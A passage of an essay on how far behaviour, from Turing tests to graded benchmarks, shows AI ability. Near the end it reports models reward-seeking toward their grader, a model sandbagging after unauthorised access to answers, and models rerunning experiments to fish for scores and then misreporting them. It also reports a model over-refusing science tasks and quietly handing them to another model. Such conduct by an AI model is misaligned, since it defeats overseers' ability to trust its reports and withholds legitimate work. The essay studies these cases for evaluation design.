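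Even the shape of our bodies would affect the answers. Someone with eyes on their knees would have unusual associations with crawling and long trousers. Enough questions would reveal this, even though nobody thinks the position of our eyes has anything to do with intelligence.

Language models have now passed short tests without living a human life, but this doesn't quite refute French. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) limited his claim to a "rigorously administered" test, and Jones and Bergen's judges had no survey of teddy bears' names to draw on. Still, his reasoning looks weaker than it did, because people's associations leave traces in what they write, and a machine can pick up many of them from text without ever seeing a pile of leaves. The Stanford entry also doubts that people agree as much as French assumes. One of its authors thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy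 bear, because it sounds like "fugly". But the climbers' questions about fear suggest that some experiences were still hard to fake, at least for that model.

### Putting numbers on a pass

Block's lookup table passes the Turing test without being intelligent, while an intelligent machine that thinks nothing like us fails it. Bayes's theorem shows how much each of these errors affects what we should conclude from a pass.

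Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a machine has general intelligence, and that 90% of machines with general intelligence would pass. Let *f* be the share of other machines that would pass. After a pass, the probability that the machine has general intelligence is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*).

The table works this out for 1,000 machines, of which 100 have general intelligence.

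| | If 5% of other machines pass | If 60% of other machines pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passes by the 100 machines with general intelligence | 90 | 90 |
| Passes by the 900 other machines | 45 | 540 |
| Probability of general intelligence after a pass | 67% | 14% |

With the lower value of *f*, a pass turns an unlikely idea into a likely one. With the higher value, it barely changes anything.

Attribution bias raises *f*. Judges who find sense in vague replies, or who forgive mistakes because the witness is supposedly a foreign schoolboy, will pass machines that can do little else. The three-party form only partly corrects for this.

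Building a machine for the test also raises *f*. *HAL* (2026), for instance, describes a way to make language models more humanlike. The researchers gave GPT-5 the pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and asked it to pick the human and list its reasons. It was right about 65% of the time, and they used its reasons to work out what makes a conversation seem human. A model that learned from such a list might pass more often without getting better at anything else.

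Nobody knows the true value of *f*, because we have no set of machines already known to have or lack general intelligence. A single value also covers very different machines. ELIZA won far fewer than half its games, so *f* is close to zero for simple scripts. It could be very high for fluent language models with good personas, even if they did everything except conversation badly. A pass is therefore very strong evidence that a machine isn't a simple script like ELIZA, but much weaker evidence about what it can do besides talk.

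The assumption that 90% of generally intelligent machines would pass is also generous, since a capable machine can fail by being too polite or knowing too much. If only 30% of them passed, while 60% of other machines did, a pass would lower the probability of general intelligence from 10% to about 5%. This could happen if developers of weak systems worked mainly on making them seem human, while developers of capable systems rarely tried to.

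Repeating the test makes its result more reliable but may not make it more valid. The Stanford entry argues, correctly, that enough long games with varied and skilled opponents would make a lucky pass as unlikely as we want. But a machine may pass because of a misconception that most judges share. If so, it will pass again with the next group of judges for the same reason, and in the 60% case the probability will stay at 14% however many games we add.

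### How we judge other people

Turing's best-known defence of the test is that we have no better evidence that other people think. You can't observe anyone else's thinking, so if you deny that a machine thinks when it talks as well as your neighbour, you should also doubt that your neighbour thinks. Turing observed that people avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

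He also compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. Someone who had only memorised the sonnet would struggle with that question.

This is a good argument against demanding proof from machines that no person could give, but a weaker defence of relying on a short chat. When a stranger talks sensibly for five minutes, we assume that they could also learn a card game and find their way home, because in people these abilities nearly always occur together. Freire and colleagues argue that language models disrupt this association between language and other mental capacities. If so, we should infer less from five minutes of conversation with a machine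 than from the same conversation with a person.

Even with people, we don't judge ability by conversation alone when much depends on the judgment. For example, a hospital wouldn't hire someone as a surgeon just because they could pass for one in conversation.

### Intelligence in the eye of the judge

Proudfoot's reading of Turing leads to another defence of the test. In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. If intelligence depends partly on the observer's response, a judge can't be wrong about it in the way they can be wrong about a machine's weight. Block thought it silly to make intelligence depend on how gullible people are, but on Proudfoot's reading, Turing would accept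 some dependence of that kind.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, William Rapaport (2026) defends a similar view. He compares the judge in a Turing test to the judge in a televised cooking competition, whose verdict depends on personal taste as well as the dish. He thinks whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". People do this constantly, often without realising they are judging anything. For example, someone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search has treated it as equal to an answer from a knowledgeable person.

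This may well be right about the everyday word "intelligent", which could be partly like "funny" or "tasty". But it implies that GPT-4.5 became more intelligent when it received the persona prompt, and that it will become less intelligent if judges learn to recognise it. We could reasonably say that about charm, but not about the ability to find a fault in a program, which doesn't depend on the audience.

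Rapaport thinks some judges are better than others. He borrows Dennett's distinction between credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation with the machine, and incredulous ones, who probe it aggressively. He says language models satisfy the credulous judges but not the incredulous ones, who would want to see planning, memory, a concern for truth and much else. He admits that such a list may soon be outdated, and part of it already is, since language models now work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

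His preference for incredulous judges is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence depends on how the judge sees the machine. Incredulous judges seem to be better because they check whether the machine can plan and remember, and these abilities don't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

### Looking inside the machine

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro defends behavioural evidence against people who accept it from some beings but not others. He describes how people repeatedly first decide that a certain kind of being can't be intelligent, then dismiss anything intelligent it does as imitation. Thomas Jefferson dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley, a Black woman, in this way, and scientists long did the same with crows that make tools. Gilestro challenges AI sceptics to say in advance what result would change their minds.

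He also proposes combining behaviour with evidence about how a machine works. If *I* stands for intelligence, *B* for the behavioural evidence and *M* for the evidence about mechanism, then

P(*I* | *B*, *M*) ∝ P(*B*, *M* | *I*) × P(*I*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a sceptic insists that real intelligence also requires some hidden essence, which makes no difference to either *B* or *M*. No evidence could then bear on whether a machine has this essence, so the sceptic will finish with the same belief they started with.

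In the 60% case of the worked example, the odds of general intelligence after a pass were 1 to 6. Evidence about how the machine works can change those odds. Suppose researchers examine the machine and find general procedures instead of stored replies. If they would find these in 80% of passing machines with general intelligence but only 20% of other passing machines, the odds rise to 4 to 6, a probability of 40%.

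This kind of evidence would expose Block's machine, because anyone who looked inside would find the table. It is less useful for judging how broad a machine's abilities are. One of Gilestro's examples comes from GPT-2 small, an early, weak language model that nobody thinks has general intelligence. Researchers found 26 components in it that work together to choose the right name to complete a sentence. If 80% of the other passing machines also contained organised procedures, finding such procedures would leave the probability at 14%.

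Gilestro thinks that many people who had taken the Turing test seriously dismissed it as a test of mere fluency or deception once machines passed. Some probably did, but as he acknowledges, many philosophers had rejected it long before. The worry about *f* also meets his challenge, because it implies that a sceptic should be persuaded by success in a test that very few machines without general intelligence could pass.

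### Five minutes or no limit

A sufficiently demanding Turing test might be a test of that kind. The game's basic design allows an expert to question both witnesses for a week. She could invent a board game, teach it to them and play it with each. She could ask for a proof, point out a gap and ask for a repair, then return the next day and refer to something from the first morning. A machine couldn't get through this by posing as an evasive teenager. If the expert can check the answers, it can appear to solve new problems only by solving them. Even Block, before he introduces his table, finds it hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

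The philosopher Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that success in the imitation game is only one example of what an intelligent being can do. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford entry answers that conversation draws on many abilities, including arithmetic, memory and an understanding of the rules of games, and that a machine couldn't be startlingly good at the game without being good at much else. This reply is convincing if the judge tests those abilities, but much less so if the judge only makes small talk, such as asking what the witness did at the weekend.

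An expert would also recognize many intelligent machines as machines, for the reasons French gave. Suppose that only 20% of machines with general intelligence could pass her test, along with 0.5% of other machines. If we again start from a probability of 10%, a pass would be strong evidence of general intelligence, raising its probability to 82%, while a failure would lower it only to about 8%.

None of the recent experiments came close to this. Jones and Bergen leave games of an hour or more, expert judges and rewards for accuracy to future work. If somebody runs such a test, the verdict may be the least informative part. An expert who had watched a machine learn her board game and repair its proof would know it could do both, even if a slip on the third day had revealed which witness was the machine.

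## What follows for behavioural tests of AI capability

Behaviour can be good evidence of ability even if people see minds too readily. We find out whether a student can do calculus, for example, by watching what the student does. Some critics of language models have come close to recommending that we stop inferring abilities from behaviour altogether, but this would rule out good tests along with bad ones.

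### The overattribution heuristic

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on two people messaging each other from separate islands. After a while, it starts answering in place of one of them. It could keep up small talk, which mainly serves a social purpose and only has to sound coherent. But it would struggle with a question about a coconut catapult or an approaching bear, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller think a model that learns only from text has the same problem, which researchers call a lack of symbol grounding.

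In 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed a popular video's claim that a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout "realizes" it should dig a tunnel through the wall. He argued that the program had no idea what a tunnel or a wall was, since programs of this kind often failed when experimenters changed a game slightly. He thinks neural networks lack the internal symbols they would need to learn general rules.

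Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds a common rule behind these arguments and calls it the overattribution heuristic. Under this rule, behaviour is no evidence that a machine has a cognitive ability unless some theory gives us a reason to expect that ability, for example because the machine has symbol grounding. The rule is meant to guard against the ELIZA effect, but it would also undermine organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities by observing what they do.

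Rushing points out that if failing a test is evidence against an ability, passing it must be evidence for that ability. A crude version of the rule, which counts failure as evidence against the ability but success as no evidence either way, therefore breaks the laws of probability. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a machine has an ability and a 50% chance that it will pass a test for it. If a failure would lower your confidence to 30%, a pass must raise it to 70%, because the two have to average out at 50%. If a pass left your confidence unchanged, you would know in advance that testing could only lower it, so you might as well lower it before the test.

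Rushing therefore gives the heuristic a more charitable form. Let *H* mean that the machine has the ability, *E* that it passes the test, and *A* that it has the feature the theory requires. The heuristic then makes four claims:

- *P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*): a pass alone tells us nothing about the ability.
- *P*(*H* | *E*, *A*) > *P*(*H* | *A*): if the machine has the feature, a pass is evidence of the ability.
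- *P*(*H* | not *E*, not *A*) < *P*(*H* | not *A*): if it lacks the feature, a failure is evidence against the ability.
- *P*(*H* | *E*, *A*) > *P*(*H* | *E*): a pass is more convincing if we also know that the machine has the feature.

Each claim sounds reasonable, but Rushing proves that together they imply *P*(*A* | not *E*) > *P*(*A* | *E*). This means that failing the test is evidence that the machine has the feature critics say it lacks. Suppose, for example, that 200 machines take a language test and half of them pass.

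| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| With symbol grounding | 25, of which 20 understand language | 50, of which 30 understand language |
| Without symbol grounding | 75, of which 15 understand language | 50, of which 5 understand language |
| All machines | 100, of which 35 understand language | 100, of which 35 understand language |

Among machines with grounding, 80% of those that passed understand language, against 60% of those that failed. Among machines without it, the figures are 20% and 10%. Passing therefore predicts understanding within each group but not overall, as the heuristic requires. The overall rates can be equal only because grounding is rarer among the machines that passed. If it were at least as common among them, a larger share of them would understand language than of those that failed.

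Rushing thinks this result is absurd. It would mean a rubbish bin becomes more likely to have symbol grounding when it doesn't answer your question, while a student who answers you becomes less likely to have it. Grounding is supposed to help produce sensible answers, so a sensible answer should count as evidence of grounding.

A defender of the heuristic has to give up one of the four claims, and Rushing argues that it can only be the first, that a pass alone tells us nothing. If a pass by a machine with grounding counted against understanding, a person's sensible remarks would be a reason to doubt that the person understood them. If failure by a machine without grounding counted in favour of understanding, a table's silence would suggest that it knew English. The absurd result still follows even if understanding is impossible without grounding, so that failure tells us nothing more about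 whether a machine that lacks it understands.

Rushing also objects to the fallback claim that a pass is very weak evidence. If a pass raises the probability of the ability by a tiny amount *ε*, then the gap between the probability after a pass and the probability after a failure is *ε* / *P*(not *E*), where *P*(not *E*) is the probability of a failure. If that gap is tiny, passing makes almost no difference, and in most cases the absurd result returns. If the gap isn't tiny, *P*(not *E*) must be tiny, so nearly everything passes and sophisticated behaviour is common in the world.

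This second argument is less convincing than the first. Rushing's own mathematics allows an exception when a pass makes very little difference among machines without the feature, and that is roughly what Bender and Koller believe. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 machines have grounding. Nine of them pass a test, and so do 330 of the other 990. Eight of those nine understand language, and so does one of the 330, but none of the machines that failed do. A pass raises the probability of understanding from 0.9% to 2.7%, still very low. It also raises the probability of grounding, from 1% to 2.7%, so nothing absurd follows.

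Sophisticated behaviour can plausibly be called common among chatbots. Nearly every current language model writes fluent paragraphs, so fluency does little to identify the models that have some further ability. Someone who claimed that behaviour is no evidence of ability can therefore drop that claim and still distrust many tests. But the distrust then depends, as it does for the Turing test, on how often machines without the ability pass.

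Rushing recommends keeping several theories of how a machine might produce its behaviour and weighing them by how likely they are. If a machine does something that your favourite theory rules out, you should lose some confidence in the theory. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so if a critic were completely certain that text-trained models have no grounding and that nothing can understand language without it, nothing a machine did could change the critic's mind.

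### Moving the goalposts

Gilestro uses the term "mimicry trap" for treating every success as mere imitation. Jefferson dismissed Phillis Wheatley's poems as imitation even though eighteen prominent Bostonians had questioned her in 1772 about the classics and her own work, and signed a statement that she had written the poems.

Gilestro thinks people have treated machines in a similar way. People saw chess as a sign of intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, then dismissed it as mere calculation. The same happened with Go in 2016, and later with professional exams and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the pattern by saying that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet".

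One of Gilestro's examples is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues of how well language models and people judge whether news sources are reliable. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sources that experts considered unreliable, while people did about as well as chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless warned that the models' success might be an "illusion of knowledge", because the models relied on associations between words. Gilestro objects that nobody judged the people as harshly, even though they had failed.

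That complaint about a double standard is fair, but the worry can be tested. A model might recognise a well-known unreliable site because it has read other people's opinions of it. If so, it should do much worse on new sites that nobody has written about.

Changing a criterion can also be reasonable. Many people once expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else, which showed that chess doesn't require broad intelligence, so it was right to stop treating chess as a sign of it. Similarly, a persona prompt can double a model's win rate, which is a good reason to put less weight on a five-minute Turing test, whoever passes it. Critics who change their criterion for such a reason should be able to name a test they would accept instead, and be willing to apply it to people.

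Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who don't meet this standard. They discuss the remark that a language model is "just a next-token predictor", meaning that its training only rewards predicting the next piece of text. They reply that evolution only rewards leaving descendants, so we could call ourselves "next-child producers". A simple goal can produce a complicated system. They exempt Bender and Koller, who at least say what they think is missing.

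Hussain and colleagues also warn that people have the opposite bias, the belief that human thought is too special for anything else to share. They link this bias to algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely on a human adviser even when a program gives equally good or better advice. A rule that guards only against overestimating machines would make this bias worse.

### Morgan's canon

Animal psychologists faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when much of their evidence consisted of stories about clever pets. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it.

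Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him learn to do it. Tony used to push his head through the railings in various places, and one day he happened to lift the latch. It took him weeks to do it reliably. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood how latches work.

Morgan's canon resembles the overattribution heuristic, but is much easier to defend. Under the canon, opening the gate can still be evidence of understanding, but another explanation fits equally well, so we should look for evidence that distinguishes the two. For instance, we could fit the gate with a different latch, just as Pfungst asked Clever Hans questions that nobody present could answer. Morgan later added that his canon allows for higher abilities in an animal if we have independent evidence of them.

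The canon can also mislead people. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike abilities in animals, whatever the animals do. He thought that when a chimpanzee comforts a companion much as a person would, the simplest explanation is that similar feelings motivate the chimpanzee and the person, because the two species are closely related.

Language models aren't related to us by evolution. Gilestro replies that octopuses are barely related to us either, since our ancestors separated over 600 million years ago, and we still judge their intelligence by how they solve problems. That seems right, although it leaves open which explanation of a machine's success is the simplest. The machine may have copied the answer or exploited a fault in the test. In a conversation, the judge may also have imagined the ability, though some tests can rule out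 this last explanation entirely.

### From impressions to proofs

Tests of AI differ greatly in how much their results depend on somebody's impression.

| Evidence | What settles the result | What a generous judge could change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | How human or intelligent the machine seems | Nearly everything |
| Preference votes | Which of two replies people like better | The whole ranking, if voters share a taste for flattery |
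| Selected transcripts | What readers make of examples that somebody chose | Nearly everything |
| Open-ended work | Whether experts think it is good enough | Borderline cases, or more if the standard is vague |
| Questions with hidden answers | Whether the reply matches the answer key | Very little |
| Working software | Whether the program runs and passes its tests | Very little |
| Computer-checked proofs | Whether every step follows by the rules of logic | Nothing about whether the proof is valid |

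In a preference vote, people usually see two replies without knowing which model wrote which. This stops them from favouring a company they admire, but not from preferring an answer that merely sounds right.

To judge an ability from selected transcripts, we need to know how many attempts there were and how much help the machine received. After testing GPT-4, METR reported that the model had deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Rushing describes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's objection that GPT-4 needed a lot of prompting and guidance. Someone who reads only the best part of a transcript can miss that help, much as a psychic's client may remember only the guess that fitted.

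Open-ended work still needs human judges, because no program can reliably tell whether a chart is clear or an article is worth reading. The research group Epoch AI gave models realistic tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October version with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of many standard benchmarks. Generous grading clearly didn't produce this result, though we can't rule out that the graders were too strict.

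Software tasks are much easier to score objectively, because a judge's impression of a model doesn't affect whether its program runs. METR estimates how long various tasks would take a skilled person, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 2026. By November, METR was having trouble keeping up with the models' progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming more difficult to measure.

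Judges have the least influence over a computer-checked proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) recounts that Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first such theory in 1954. Physicists had relied on these theories for decades without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The AI system proved that it is. The proof is written in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The program would reject a proof with a gap, however fluent or impressive the surrounding text was.

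People still have to check that the machine has proved the intended statement. Someone could announce a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, but give the computer only the statement that there are infinitely many primes. The proof would be valid, but it would only establish a theorem that Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago.

A committee of five experts therefore examined OpenAI's work. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking that the work's definitions matched the standard ones. Later that month, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. A more generous committee might have accepted the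 weaker theorem, but its generosity could not have helped the AI pass the stronger tests.

The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. This affects how much of the achievement we should attribute to the AI, but it doesn't mean that the AI only seemed able to do mathematics, the way a cold reader only seems to know a client's past.

A proof in one field doesn't show general intelligence, and the tasks that are easiest to score may not represent the rest. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this point about AI research benchmarks, which mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verified results. A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. We therefore have to choose between broad tests that depend on people's impressions and narrower tests that don't, or use several of each.

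### Satisfying the scorer

Replacing the human judge with a program removes the judge's biases, but a machine may learn to score well without doing what the test's designers wanted. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this teaches models to do the task or to do whatever the grader scores highly.

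We usually can't tell the two kinds of model apart by watching them, because they behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and another copy on documents which said the opposite.

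Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. Someone who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have thought it very trustworthy.

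Later versions of the models might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues ran other comparisons about trivial preferences, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop someone preferred. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Their behaviour changed much less when the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader. This makes better absorption a less likely explanation, although the trend varied between tasks and safety training might have affected the results.

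In a test of ability, it doesn't always matter why a model behaves as it does. If the only way to pass is to write a working program, a model that passes can write working programs. If there is an easier way to pass, the result is weaker evidence of that ability. In a test of honesty or safety, the reason for the model's behaviour matters much more, because we want to know what it will do when no grader is present.

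A model can also deliberately score too low. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Turing expected machines to make similar deliberate mistakes to seem human, but this test did not involve seeming human.

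Human readers can also be fooled when a machine describes its own results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report an experiment by Epoch AI that tested whether models could invent a new training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

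On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for that, its share fell to 15%. Fable's method didn't help. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points above the method's true level.

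The models' records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, while Sol's left them out. Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but a reader who trusted the reports would have credited the models with a discovery they hadn't made.

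Automatic tests can underestimate a model as well. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of puzzle games with the official software, and 38.3% with two further settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the model was the same in both cases, so the lower score partly reflected the software settings.

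Refusals cause a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the test Agents' Last Exam, often because it mistook science questions for dangerous ones. The system then passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, without mentioning this in its reply. As with the Turk, somebody who looked only at the answers wouldn't have known what produced them. The evaluators found out from a separate log and reported results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself.

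Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks and could verify only one. It found three flawed and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

### Controls

Experimenters can prevent many of these errors, but different errors need different precautions. Experts who mark open-ended work can mark human and machine answers together without knowing which is which. This prevents them from being generous to a machine because they expect it to be brilliant, or harsh because they resent it. Blind marking works less well if the machine has a recognisable style. The person who sets the task may also need to be ignorant of the answer, in case they give it away without noticing, as Clever Hans's questioners did.

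To detect memorised answers, which blinding won't reveal, experimenters can alter the task, for instance by changing the numbers in a problem or the layout of a game. Rushing describes Go programs that played better than any person but were vulnerable to a strategy of encirclement that a good player can easily detect. The programs did beat champions, but people were wrong to assume that they understood the game as champions do. People also make mistakes when a familiar task changes, so it helps to give them the altered version too and compare the drop in their scores with the drop in the machine's.

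Problems that appeared after a model's training ended are an exception to Gilestro's complaint that critics can attribute any success to something in the training data, so no result could ever satisfy them. Epoch's experiment also shows how much prior exposure can matter. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper on the human method in training, got the highest score, and Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory.

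Developers who know what kind of test is coming can train for it even without seeing the questions, so Armstrong wants unannounced tests outside a machine's own field. In *General intelligence test*, he defines general intelligence as not performing stupidly in a new environment. He worries that ordinary conversation may be less varied than it seems, so that a machine could learn to handle most of it from the enormous number of examples online. He would therefore test machines on practical problems of any kind instead. In the discussion under *The flawed Turing test*, he also suggests cutting a machine off from the internet for a while and then testing it on ideas that appeared during that time.

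Readers objected that people fail in unfamiliar environments too, and that many couldn't find a typo in a web page's code, for example. Armstrong accepts that individual people are stupid in many areas and that his test is unfair to machines. He couldn't think of a test that would reliably recognise general intelligence without also passing machines that lack it. His test is therefore more useful when a machine passes than when it fails. It also works only while the tasks stay secret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the private questions.

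Sometimes a test is easier than it looks. Experimenters can check for this by giving the test to a program that obviously lacks the ability, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA. For the experiment on training methods, a suitable baseline would be the old method, rerun as many times as the models reran their own methods. If the old method's best score was equally good, the supposed improvement was luck.

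Tricks that nobody on the research team has thought of are harder to guard against, and Project Alpha shows why it can help to consult somebody who deceives people for a living. For an AI test, this could be a programmer whose job is to get the highest possible score without doing the task. The programmer might edit the test file, look for the answer key or report only the best of many runs. The developers need to block every method that works before they trust a machine's score. Besides deliberate cheating, the adviser has to consider shortcuts that a machine could learn without anyone intending it.

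Researchers can also look for evidence of how a machine gets its answers. Gilestro describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it a board, but found that it had developed an internal representation of where the pieces were. This makes it much less likely that the model was only repeating sequences it had seen. Other researchers found that a network had learned a general procedure for a type of arithmetic, which also worked on sums that weren't in its training data.

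Such evidence is useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model's goal could be either to do the task or to get its grader's approval. Some models reason about their graders without writing it down, and Højmark and colleagues note that researchers have found signs of this in the models' internal activity.
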